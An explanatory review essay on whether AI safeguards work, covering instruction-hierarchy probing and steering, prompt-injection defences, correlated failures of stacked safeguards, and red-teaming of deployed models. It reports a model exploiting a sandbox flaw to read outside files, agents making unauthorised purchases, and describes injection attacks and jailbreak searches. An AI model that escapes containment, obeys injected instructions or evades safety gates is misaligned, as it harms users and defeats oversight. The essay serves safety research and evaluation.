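A probe's success at predicting which instruction a model will follow is poor evidence that the model has a working instruction hierarchy. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only a tenth of conflicts, yet its outcomes were at least as easy to predict as those of gpt-oss-20b, for which the system channel does give an instruction an advantage. A model that reliably follows the user can be just as predictable as one that reliably follows the system message.

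In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), Leong found a similar gap in models that call tools. Probes identified markers of an instruction's source almost perfectly, but interventions on the activations did not show that those markers determined whether the model called the tool.

### Steering the model towards the system message

Steering tests whether a signal has any effect on behaviour. While the model writes, the researcher changes its activations from h to

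h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction, usually taken from a probe, and α is the strength of the push. If v matters to the decision, pushing along it should change which instruction the model follows.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four conflicts: JSON versus plain English, bullets versus numbers, past versus present tense, and "Hello" versus "Greetings". They tested each conflict both ways round and excluded broken replies from the score. Without this exclusion, one setting would have appeared to double compliance, even though 98.3% of its replies were repetitive loops.

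Without steering, the model followed the system message in 13.2% of usable replies. Steering at layer 12 with the best direction, the average of four probes (one for each conflict), raised this to 53.0%. At a strength of 5, the averaged direction reached 39.5%, compared with at most 26% for any single probe.

The direction that separated the two outcomes best raised compliance only to 0.156. Its formula helps to explain how a good predictor can be a poor lever:

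v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two outcomes, and Σ measures how much the activations vary within each outcome. Dividing by that variation favours numbers that differ reliably between the outcomes, even if only slightly. Suppose one number differs by 10, with a standard deviation of 10, and another by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they vary independently, the formula gives them weights of 0.1 and 100. The second number predicts the outcome very well, but changing it leaves most of the difference between the outcomes unchanged.

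Even the successful direction may not represent "obey the system". For the lists and the greetings, steering worked whichever option the system message asked for, but for JSON and tense it worked for only one of the two options. It made the model write plain English when the system message asked for it, but not JSON. It also moved the model from the past tense to the present, but not the reverse. A direction that favoured plain English and the present tense would produce the same pattern in those two conflicts.

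Some of the apparent success on tense also came from a scoring error. The program counted any reply without past-tense verbs as present tense, so it accepted replies in the future tense. One steered reply to a question about saving money consisted of predictions that the user would not be able to save any.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had encountered a more serious version of this problem on the same model. Zeng steered the model along the difference between its average activations in system-user conflicts and in conflicts where one instruction claimed majority support. Stronger steering shortened the answer when the system message asked for fewer than five words and the user asked for at least 30, but steering also shortened it when the two requests were swapped. When the system message asked for the short answer, steering in a random direction with the same strength shortened answers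 too.

In another test, steering made the model use the word "like" 20 times when the system message required at least ten uses, and 339 times when it required fewer than two. Zeng concluded that steering strengthened instruction-following regardless of who gave the instruction. These were individual examples, but they show why a steering test needs to try each of the opposing instructions in the system message.

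Zeng also estimated how much each instruction contributed to the first word of the reply. The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. In conflicts between a majority and a minority, the majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0% of prompts, although both were in the user's message. A phrase about what most professionals do seems to influence this model more than the system channel does.

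Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering results are therefore evidence that researchers can influence how one model resolves some conflicts by intervening inside it. All four conflicts were about format or style, and the successful direction came from probes trained on the same four. It is still unknown whether that direction would work on an unfamiliar conflict or one about safety.

### Shortcuts in learning roles

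Training a model to respect the system message may not teach it to treat the channel itself as a source of authority. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on that of Wallace and colleagues. They then gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. An extra sentence told it to ignore these restrictions. If the model gave the system channel more authority, this sentence should have had more effect in the system message than in the user's.

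| Model | Refusals with the extra sentence in the user's message | Refusals with it in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The fine-tuned model refused almost every time, wherever the sentence appeared. Training had made it *less* sensitive to the channel, apparently by teaching it to reject a certain kind of sentence. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a benchmark that put such sentences only in the user's message.

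Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it could not memorise attacks. The system message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user's text could be read as material for the task or as a separate request. The correct response always treated it as material. The model's success rate at resisting attacks rose from 0–10% to 33–90% across four test sets.

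The model had still learned a shortcut, which was to follow the kinds of task that had appeared in system messages during training, whichever message they were in. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this, and resistance to attempts to extract the system message rose from 33% to 96% on one set.

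The improved model relied on a different shortcut, obeying whatever came nearest the beginning of the text. In one test it resisted every attack, but its success rate fell below 50% when the researchers inserted general advice, such as to be truthful, before the main instruction. Inserting empty tokens had a similar effect, so distance from the beginning mattered even when the added text had no meaning.

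Developers' system messages often open with general advice, so this weakness could matter outside the laboratory. Consistent with this, when Laddha and colleagues put the operator's instruction inside a realistic prompt of about 200 words, its win rate fell from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b and from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b. But they also placed the competing instructions inside longer texts, so distance from the beginning may not be the only cause.

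### Marking rank in the input itself

Wang and colleagues suspected that models use shortcuts because the chat format contains too little information about roles. Usually only a few special tokens mark where a message begins and who sent it. The researchers therefore changed the numbers that encode each token's position, leaving a gap of several hundred between the system's last token and the user's first. With the original training data, this raised Llama's resistance to extraction from 33% to 62%, but raised its resistance to task-hijacking attacks only from 33% to 37%.

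A more direct approach is to mark every token with its role. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, give each role its own list of numbers, which the model learns during fine-tuning. The system adds this list to the usual representation of every token in that role:

final representation = token embedding + role embedding.

The model therefore receives a different input for the word "delete" in a system message than in a web page. An attacker who writes the web page can imitate a special token but cannot change the role embedding, because the software around the model assigns it.

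Wu and colleagues tested role embeddings on Llama-2-13B, using training data that contained no attacks. The model's average resistance to four prompt injections was 50.6% with special tokens alone and 66.4% with role embeddings added. Against the most effective attack, which adds a fake answer to the original request and then a new instruction, resistance rose from 7.2% to 40.4%. Both versions had the same training data, so the role embeddings are the likely cause of the improvement.

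The model still fails against that attack more than half the time. Wu and colleagues tested only models with 8 or 13 billion parameters in single exchanges, and they report limited protection against attackers who adapt to the defence. The injected instructions were always in the lower-ranked text, so the results do not establish that the model treats the marks as ranks. Swapping the marks while leaving the words in place would test this, much as Wang and colleagues tested their models by swapping the messages.

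Later designs make the marks stronger. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds them again at every layer, in case the signal fades. For Llama-3.1-8B with three ranks, this takes only about 400,000 extra parameters. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates each data token's representation by 90 degrees. On Qwen3-8B, this angle separated instructions from data better than the seven other angles tested. But ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data, so it doesn't indicate whether the system's or the user's instructions take priority when they conflict.

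## Do stacked safeguards fail independently?

Even a model trained to follow the instruction hierarchy fails against some attacks, so developers add other safeguards around it and hope that one layer will catch what another misses. The extra layers help less if they all miss the same attacks.

### Deriving the joint miss rate

Suppose two layers each check every case in a set of harmful cases. Let M₁ be 1 if the first layer misses a case and 0 if it catches it, and define M₂ the same way for the second layer. The average of M₁ over all the cases is the first layer's miss rate, p₁, and the average of M₂ is the second layer's miss rate, p₂. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.

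The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It follows that

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + cov(M₁, M₂).

The correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If φ is 0, the second term is zero and the probability that both layers miss is the product of their miss rates, which is what independence means for two yes-or-no events. If φ is negative, the layers tend to miss different cases, so both miss the same case less often than independent layers would.

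A second layer can be worth having even when its failures correlate with the first layer's. If each layer misses 10% of harmful cases and the correlation between their failures (φ) is 0.5, together they miss 5.5%, so the second layer stops 45% of the harmful cases that get past the first. It would stop 90% of them if the failures were independent, and none if φ were 1.

When the two miss rates differ, φ can't reach 1, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two. If one layer misses 5% and the other 20%, φ is only 0.46 even when the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses. A φ that looks moderate can therefore mean that the weaker layer adds nothing. With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine the joint miss rate, so researchers have to measure it on the whole stack.

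### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Predictions of its reliability assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

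Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the programmers made the same mistake. For example, four assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Because computers round numbers, this can give the wrong answer in borderline cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved students from both universities, so having the same teachers can't explain them.

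Using several versions still made failures much rarer, but they remained far more common than independence would predict. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001.

Supporters of N-version programming had written that separate development would ensure a "low probability" of similar errors. In their reply, Knight and Leveson point out that nobody can test this claim without a number, whereas an experiment can refute statistical independence. Their critics argued that a more rigorous development method would have removed most of the faults. But a NASA group also rejected independence, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured.

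Interest in N-version programming has recently revived. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to generate many versions of a program, because each version now costs little.

### How difficulty makes failures coincide

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

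chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose half the inputs are hard, and each program fails on 20% of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 10% of all inputs. Two programs both fail on 4% of the hard inputs, or 2% of all inputs, which is twice the 1% expected from multiplying their overall failure rates.

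*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the variance is replaced by the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. If one method has trouble only with half of the inputs and the other only with the remaining half, the two programs never fail together. Deliberately choosing different methods could therefore make joint failures rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently.

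A single event can also disable several layers at once, which is called common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, extended the argument about diversity to computer security, where the common cause can be an attacker looking for a weakness that the layers share.

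Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and considered the independence assumption untenable. They thought diversity does improve reliability, but that the size of the improvement depends on how strongly failures are related, which is hard to measure.

Very low failure rates are especially hard to check. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 trials without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. By the same calculation, confirming a failure rate of one in ten billion for ten independent safeguards would take about 46 billion trials. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such extreme reliability. A safety argument that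 reaches a tiny failure rate by multiplying miss rates therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check in practice.

### Rules and model judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often safeguards for AI agents fail together. These safeguards are gates, which check each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes it. Yang tested five gates on 560 actions that a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

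The table compares a pair of judges with a pair made up of the rules and one judge. The values of φ follow from the formula.

| | Haiku and Opus | Rules and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| φ | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.32 | 2.06 |

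The two judges miss almost five times as many actions together as independent judges would. The number that the rules and the judge both miss is very close to the prediction for independent layers, although the rules alone are slightly less accurate than either judge.

The last row is a measure that Yang introduces. It is the number of equally good, independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate:

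n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For two layers, this is the square root of their product. For the two judges, g is 0.105, and ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3. Adding the second judge is therefore worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119) is about 2.1.

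One might expect two layers that overlap completely to score exactly 1, but they do so only if they have the same miss rate. Otherwise their joint miss rate is the smaller of the two rates, and the lowest possible score, which Yang calls the floor, is

ln(smaller miss rate) / ln(g).

The floor is 1.00 for the two judges in the table and 1.06 for the rules and the judge, so it makes little difference there. The floor matters much more when one layer is very weak. Yang also tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of the actions. The floor for this list and either judge was between 1.83 and 1.88, so even a score of 1.9 would be little evidence that the list and the judge failed independently.

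The contrast in the table holds for the other pairs too. Pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, and pairs combining rules with a judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. When Yang added one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.31 and 1.43. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends spreading safeguards across different models, but these results suggest that different kinds of mechanism matter more.

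### What another layer adds

Yang also compared adding the rule layer with adding a fourth judge when a developer already has three judges. The rule layer caught 86 of the actions that the three judges had let through, and the fourth judge caught 22. These are totals over the four ways to choose three judges from four.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value in the stack. Adding rules about cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but this did not help the stack, because at least one of the three judges had already caught each of the extra actions. The list of 50 patterns was very weak on its own, but it caught nine actions that the judges had missed.

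Yang suggests that a layer's value depends on both how it works and how well it works. If so, a weak layer of the same kind as the others should add about zero coverage. For example, a poor model judge should catch almost nothing that three better judges missed. If it caught a substantial share of what they missed, the prediction would be false. Yang had no suitable layer to test this.

The prediction still needs a number for "about zero". Testing it also requires a larger set of actions, because each group of three judges let through only 19 to 32 of the 560. If the weak judge caught one or two of those, the result would be hard to interpret.

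### Counting escalations

The gates could also request human review of an action. The pair scores above count these requests as catches, which is reasonable only if someone is there to review the action. Otherwise, the gate hasn't stopped it. The counts of what each new layer caught treat these requests as misses.

Whether a request for review counts as a catch matters most for GPT-5.5, which asked for a review of 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% when Yang counted these requests as catches and 9.8% when Yang counted them as misses. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the counting rule, and each time counting requests as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but for eight of them it had asked for a review.

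The main contrast holds under either way of counting reviews. With reviews counted as misses, pairs of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, and pairs that combined rules with a judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09.

### How far Yang's results reach

Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but seven joint misses are too few to rule out a moderate one. Before collecting the final set of judge verdicts, Yang wrote down two tests of independence. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed the stricter test after Yang corrected for running several tests. All four passed the looser one, which required φ to be between −0.3 and 0.3, but so did a pair of judges whose failures were clearly related. Yang therefore rejected the looser test as evidence of independence.

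The choice of actions also favoured the rules. Yang developed the system they come from, and the project team had added rules after seeing some of the actions in the largest of the three collections. The rules missed 52.9% of a collection about cloud services and similar topics, which they were not designed to cover. Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another team. Every gate missed most of them, and the pairs of rules and judge scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

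Most importantly, nobody was trying to get past these gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write actions that match none of them, so the rules miss every one and the joint miss rate equals the judge's. The score of 2.06 describes a fixed set of 560 actions and doesn't measure protection against someone who chooses each action to get past the gates, as red-teamers of deployed products do.

### Three quantities under attack

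Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did use attackers that adapt in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B, two open-weight models from 2023, using automated attacks designed to make the models comply with 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, which classifies both requests and replies. The others included a filter for unlikely text, two probes of the model's activations and a system prompt that encourages refusal.

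When attackers adapt, it is no longer obvious what "failing together" means. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts made for it | Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past both safeguards? |
| Joint failure on a prompt | Give both safeguards the same prompt | Do both safeguards miss this prompt? |
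| Success against the stack | Attack all the safeguards together | How often does an attacker beat the system that people actually use? |

The formula for the joint miss rate concerns only the second quantity. Suppose an attacker can get a request past either of two safeguards, but each safeguard catches the prompt that beats the other. The safeguards then share a vulnerability but never miss the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their own work confused shared vulnerability with joint failure.

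### The correlation without any safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared vulnerability by recording which requests succeeded against each safeguard and correlating the results. On Vicuna, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. This looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But they also repeated the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards. The requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the others, with an average correlation of 0.620. Safeguards could not have caused this correlation, which arises because a model complies with some requests more easily than others and the same attack tends to succeed on the same ones.

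The correlation between two safeguards therefore has to exceed 0.620 by a clear margin before it is evidence of a weakness specific to that pair. Five of the 21 pairs exceeded 0.620, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind that figure differed by up to 0.094. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that no pair stands out. The safeguards are still not independent, since an attacker who can get a request past one can usually get it past another.

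Results for joint failure on a prompt can also mislead, because two safeguards that block nothing will look as if they have the same blind spot. Two safeguards had a φ of exactly 1 on 800 shared prompts because neither blocked a single one, so both passed on whatever Vicuna replied. Two more safeguards blocked very few. Alotaibi and Ahmed discovered this by also running the prompts without safeguards, and they recommend that other researchers do the same.

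### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed next attacked the safeguards together. With the guard model included, the attack succeeded too rarely to compare with predictions, so they also tested the other six safeguards without it. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 57.3% of the requests. One would have predicted 47.3%, the share of requests that had beaten all six safeguards separately. The best of the six had let through 64.7% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by only about seven percentage points.

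They found a gap in the same direction for all four pairs of safeguards they attacked. No pair let through fewer attacks than its better safeguard did alone, so the second safeguard added cost but no measurable protection.

Combining the safeguards also made the system refuse more harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. If the full stack of seven safeguards had refused only the requests that at least one safeguard refused on its own, it would have refused 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own.

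The formula can't predict this because it assumes each layer receives the same input whether or not the others are present. In this stack, some safeguards change what the others receive. For instance, one alters the system prompt, and another replaces the user's prompt with several modified copies. Testing the layers one at a time misses these interactions.

Even the strength of a single safeguard depended on the attack. The guard model cut the success rate of the first family of attacks on Vicuna from 74% without safeguards to 3%. It cut the success rate of a second family only from 22% to 19%, although those attacks had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who had tested only the first family would have greatly overestimated the guard model's protection against the second.

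Llama 2 refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna, which made the correlations harder to measure. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the correlations between repeated runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504. This baseline was too unstable for any comparison between pairs of safeguards to be reliable. The problem is a general one with the method, because correlations between failures are harder to measure when safeguards rarely fail, which is when people most need to know them.

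### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

Two safeguards may miss the same cases because they share a flaw or because those cases are hard for any safeguard. The joint miss rate is the same either way, but the remedy is different. Adding a safeguard that works differently should help if the first two share a flaw, but it won't if the cases are hard for every available safeguard.

Researchers try to separate the two explanations by estimating how difficult each case is and checking how much correlation remains among cases of similar difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by each request's success rate against Vicuna without safeguards. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the average correlation across the 15 pairs without the guard model from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for about 71% of the correlation. On Llama 2, difficulty accounted for only 34%.

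Yang estimated an action's difficulty from how many of the *other* gates missed it. For pairs of judges, difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the extra joint failures, depending on how Yang counted reviews and whether the other gates included the rule layer. The share was higher when the other gates were all judges.

This is what one would expect if the estimate of difficulty partly measured a shared mechanism. If all model judges miss a certain kind of command because they learned from similar text, that command will look difficult, and the adjustment will attribute their joint failures to difficulty instead of to their common training. Adding a rule layer to the estimate reduces this effect but also makes the estimate a poorer guide to what judges find difficult. Yang therefore concludes that the data aren't enough to determine how much of the correlation is due to difficulty.

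Testing for one particular shared flaw is easier. Yang checked whether pairs of judges were more likely to miss disguised commands, such as encoded ones. They were less likely to miss them, which counts against disguise being the shared flaw, though there were at most three joint misses of the most heavily disguised commands.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the correlation that difficulty doesn't explain to come from the model that all their safeguards surround. To test this, they propose strengthening the model's own safety training, which should reduce that correlation. Their existing results don't support the idea, since the correlation was 0.17 on Vicuna and 0.19 on Llama 2, which has stronger safety training. But the two models also differ in other ways, and Alotaibi and Ahmed retrained the probes for Llama 2. A fair test would change only the safety training of one model and keep the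 safeguards the same.

### Shared failure modes among training methods

The same question arises for methods of making a model safe in the first place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which Leonard Dung and Florian Mai presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argues that overall risk depends heavily on whether these methods fail independently. No single method is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so several are needed. But if ten methods each fail one time in ten and always fail together, the total risk is still one in ten, not the product of their failure rates.

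Even partly correlated failures can make a stack of methods much less reliable. Suppose a condition holds 20% of the time, and each of ten methods fails half the time when it holds and never otherwise. Each method then fails 10% of the time overall. If their failures are independent of one another when the condition holds, all ten fail together with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 5,000. That is far lower than the one in ten for a single method, but about two million times higher than the one in ten billion that full independence would give.

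Dung and Mai consider seven safety methods and seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, early deception by the model, or collusion between AI systems. They judge that training on feedback from another AI and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor might fail under the same six conditions, and that training on human feedback might fail under five of those six. By this analysis, a developer who combines all three methods gets much less protection than three independent methods would provide.

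Other combinations seem to share fewer failure modes. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, these two methods clearly share only one failure mode, which is that a model may behave well in training and then generalise dangerously to new situations. Six of the seven methods have this failure mode, so stacking most of them would not remove it.

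These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable. For example, they mark one method, in which a human divides tasks among weaker AI systems, as free from deception and collusion problems in the table, but describe it as possibly prone to both in the text. The table shows only whether a method *might* fail under a condition, not how often, so we can't calculate φ or a joint failure rate from it.

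Measuring these rates will be harder than it was for Yang's gates. A filter faces thousands of separate requests, but a condition such as a tendency to collude may affect every advanced AI system at once. If the condition had not yet arisen, years without joint failures would be weak evidence of independence. Researchers can get better evidence by deliberately creating the condition, for instance by training models to collude, and counting how often each method fails and how often they fail together.

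## What has red-teaming of deployed safeguards shown?

One harmful answer would refute the claim that a product's layers always stop such answers, but developers rarely claim that much. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards around its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This wording contains no number, so a single breach wouldn't refute it.

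A failed attack is evidence of safety only against attackers with similar skill, access and time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes a safety test of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and read their users' e-mail. An automated attacker wrote malicious e-mails, revising each one after seeing how the agent had responded, and failed in all 2,638 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts formed only 100 chains of revisions, and if each chain counts as one observation, up to about 3% of chains could succeed.

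Even the 3% applies only to this attacker. Human red-teamers, who could also use calendars and shopping sites, found weaknesses. OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and released them with some known vulnerabilities, arguing that the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce.

A breach of a whole stack also doesn't show which layer failed, or whether one failure caused another. Alotaibi and Ahmed note in their review of earlier work that attackers have defeated a pipeline of safeguards stage by stage. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell this from a pipeline in which the first failure disabled the rest. To tell the difference, testers need to know each layer's output. OpenAI gave its outside red-teamers some of this information by telling them when different stages of the stack had blocked a request.

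### GPT-6 Astra alone and with its safeguards

OpenAI first tested Astra without the classifiers that surround it in production, using a fixed set of jailbreaks that other models had written to get past OpenAI's models. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks about cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0%. For one category of biological risk, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol refused 5.8%. The comparison favours Astra because the jailbreaks were designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI took half of the jailbreaks from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra could also refuse unfamiliar ones.

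These rates describe one layer. OpenAI tested its misuse monitors on different examples, so nobody can combine the results into a joint miss rate.

OpenAI then used an automated search to attack the model and its safeguards together. One part of the search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only Astra's own computing. The attackers could read the internal safeguard policies and Astra's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. Known jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on the benchmark OpenAI used, but the search found new jailbreaks that made Astra help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing.

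Four private firms also attacked the stack and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria cover how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model's abilities, so a trick that unlocked one narrow answer might not count. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the firms spent or how many attacks they tried. This makes it hard to infer an upper limit on the risk from their result, especially since OpenAI's own search, with more access, did find jailbreaks.

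The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. In OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra scored 99.8% for safety without the other layers. Extra layers shouldn't make a system refuse less, so most of the gap between 82.9% and 99.8% is probably because the two organisations chose different requests and graded the answers differently.

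Prompt-injection rates vary for similar reasons. In OpenAI's automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards on, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI's rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The number of attempts explains only part of the gap between the two tests, and the choice of attacks may explain much of the rest.

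### Switching a layer on and off

OpenAI also tested the same models with and without one layer, its confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before buying something. The agents worked in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data.

| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy | Reduction |
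|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

The policy prevented more than half of the bad outcomes for each GPT-5.6 model, but its effect on Astra was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with such actions, so there were fewer bad outcomes for the policy to prevent. A layer's value therefore depends on the model it is used with, and a developer can't assume that a result measured on one model will hold for the next.

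Removing the policy caused graceful degradation rather than collapse in every model. Even GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a bad outcome 81% of the time, in tests that OpenAI had made deliberately difficult. However, users might not consider the degradation graceful when an agent's rate of unauthorised purchases rises from 7.4% to 38.0%.

Daybreak Blue, a programme that relaxes the cybersecurity restrictions for vetted defenders, made a much larger difference. Under the standard restrictions, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. The restrictions had therefore been preventing nearly all of this work. Some limits remained under Daybreak Blue, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks.

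VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which compares prompt injection attacks with and without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards prevented about a quarter of the breaches by a persistent attacker. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed all 200 times even without safeguards, so the setting mattered more than the safeguards did.

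Anthropic's newest models allow this kind of comparison on a larger scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Running the same attacks on both would show how much the safeguards contribute to resisting them.

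When a safeguard flags a query, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of an earlier version. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the flagged queries were harmless. The figure measures inconvenience to users, since it includes false alarms and omits every harmful query the safeguards missed.

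### What counts as a breach

Developers and red-teamers sometimes disagree about whether a breach has happened. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher presented outputs as evidence of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources that would not meaningfully help anyone cause harm.

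Both replies may be correct, but they show why developers need to define a breach in advance. If the product passes a query to Opus 4.8 and that model gives a harmful answer, the answer should count as a breach in a test of the product but would not in a test of Fable 5. "Meaningful help" also needs a standard that someone other than the developer can apply, because otherwise the developer can dismiss each breach as too minor.

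In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Although Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, it refutes the claim that this sandbox was sufficient to confine the model.

### Government tests with safeguards off

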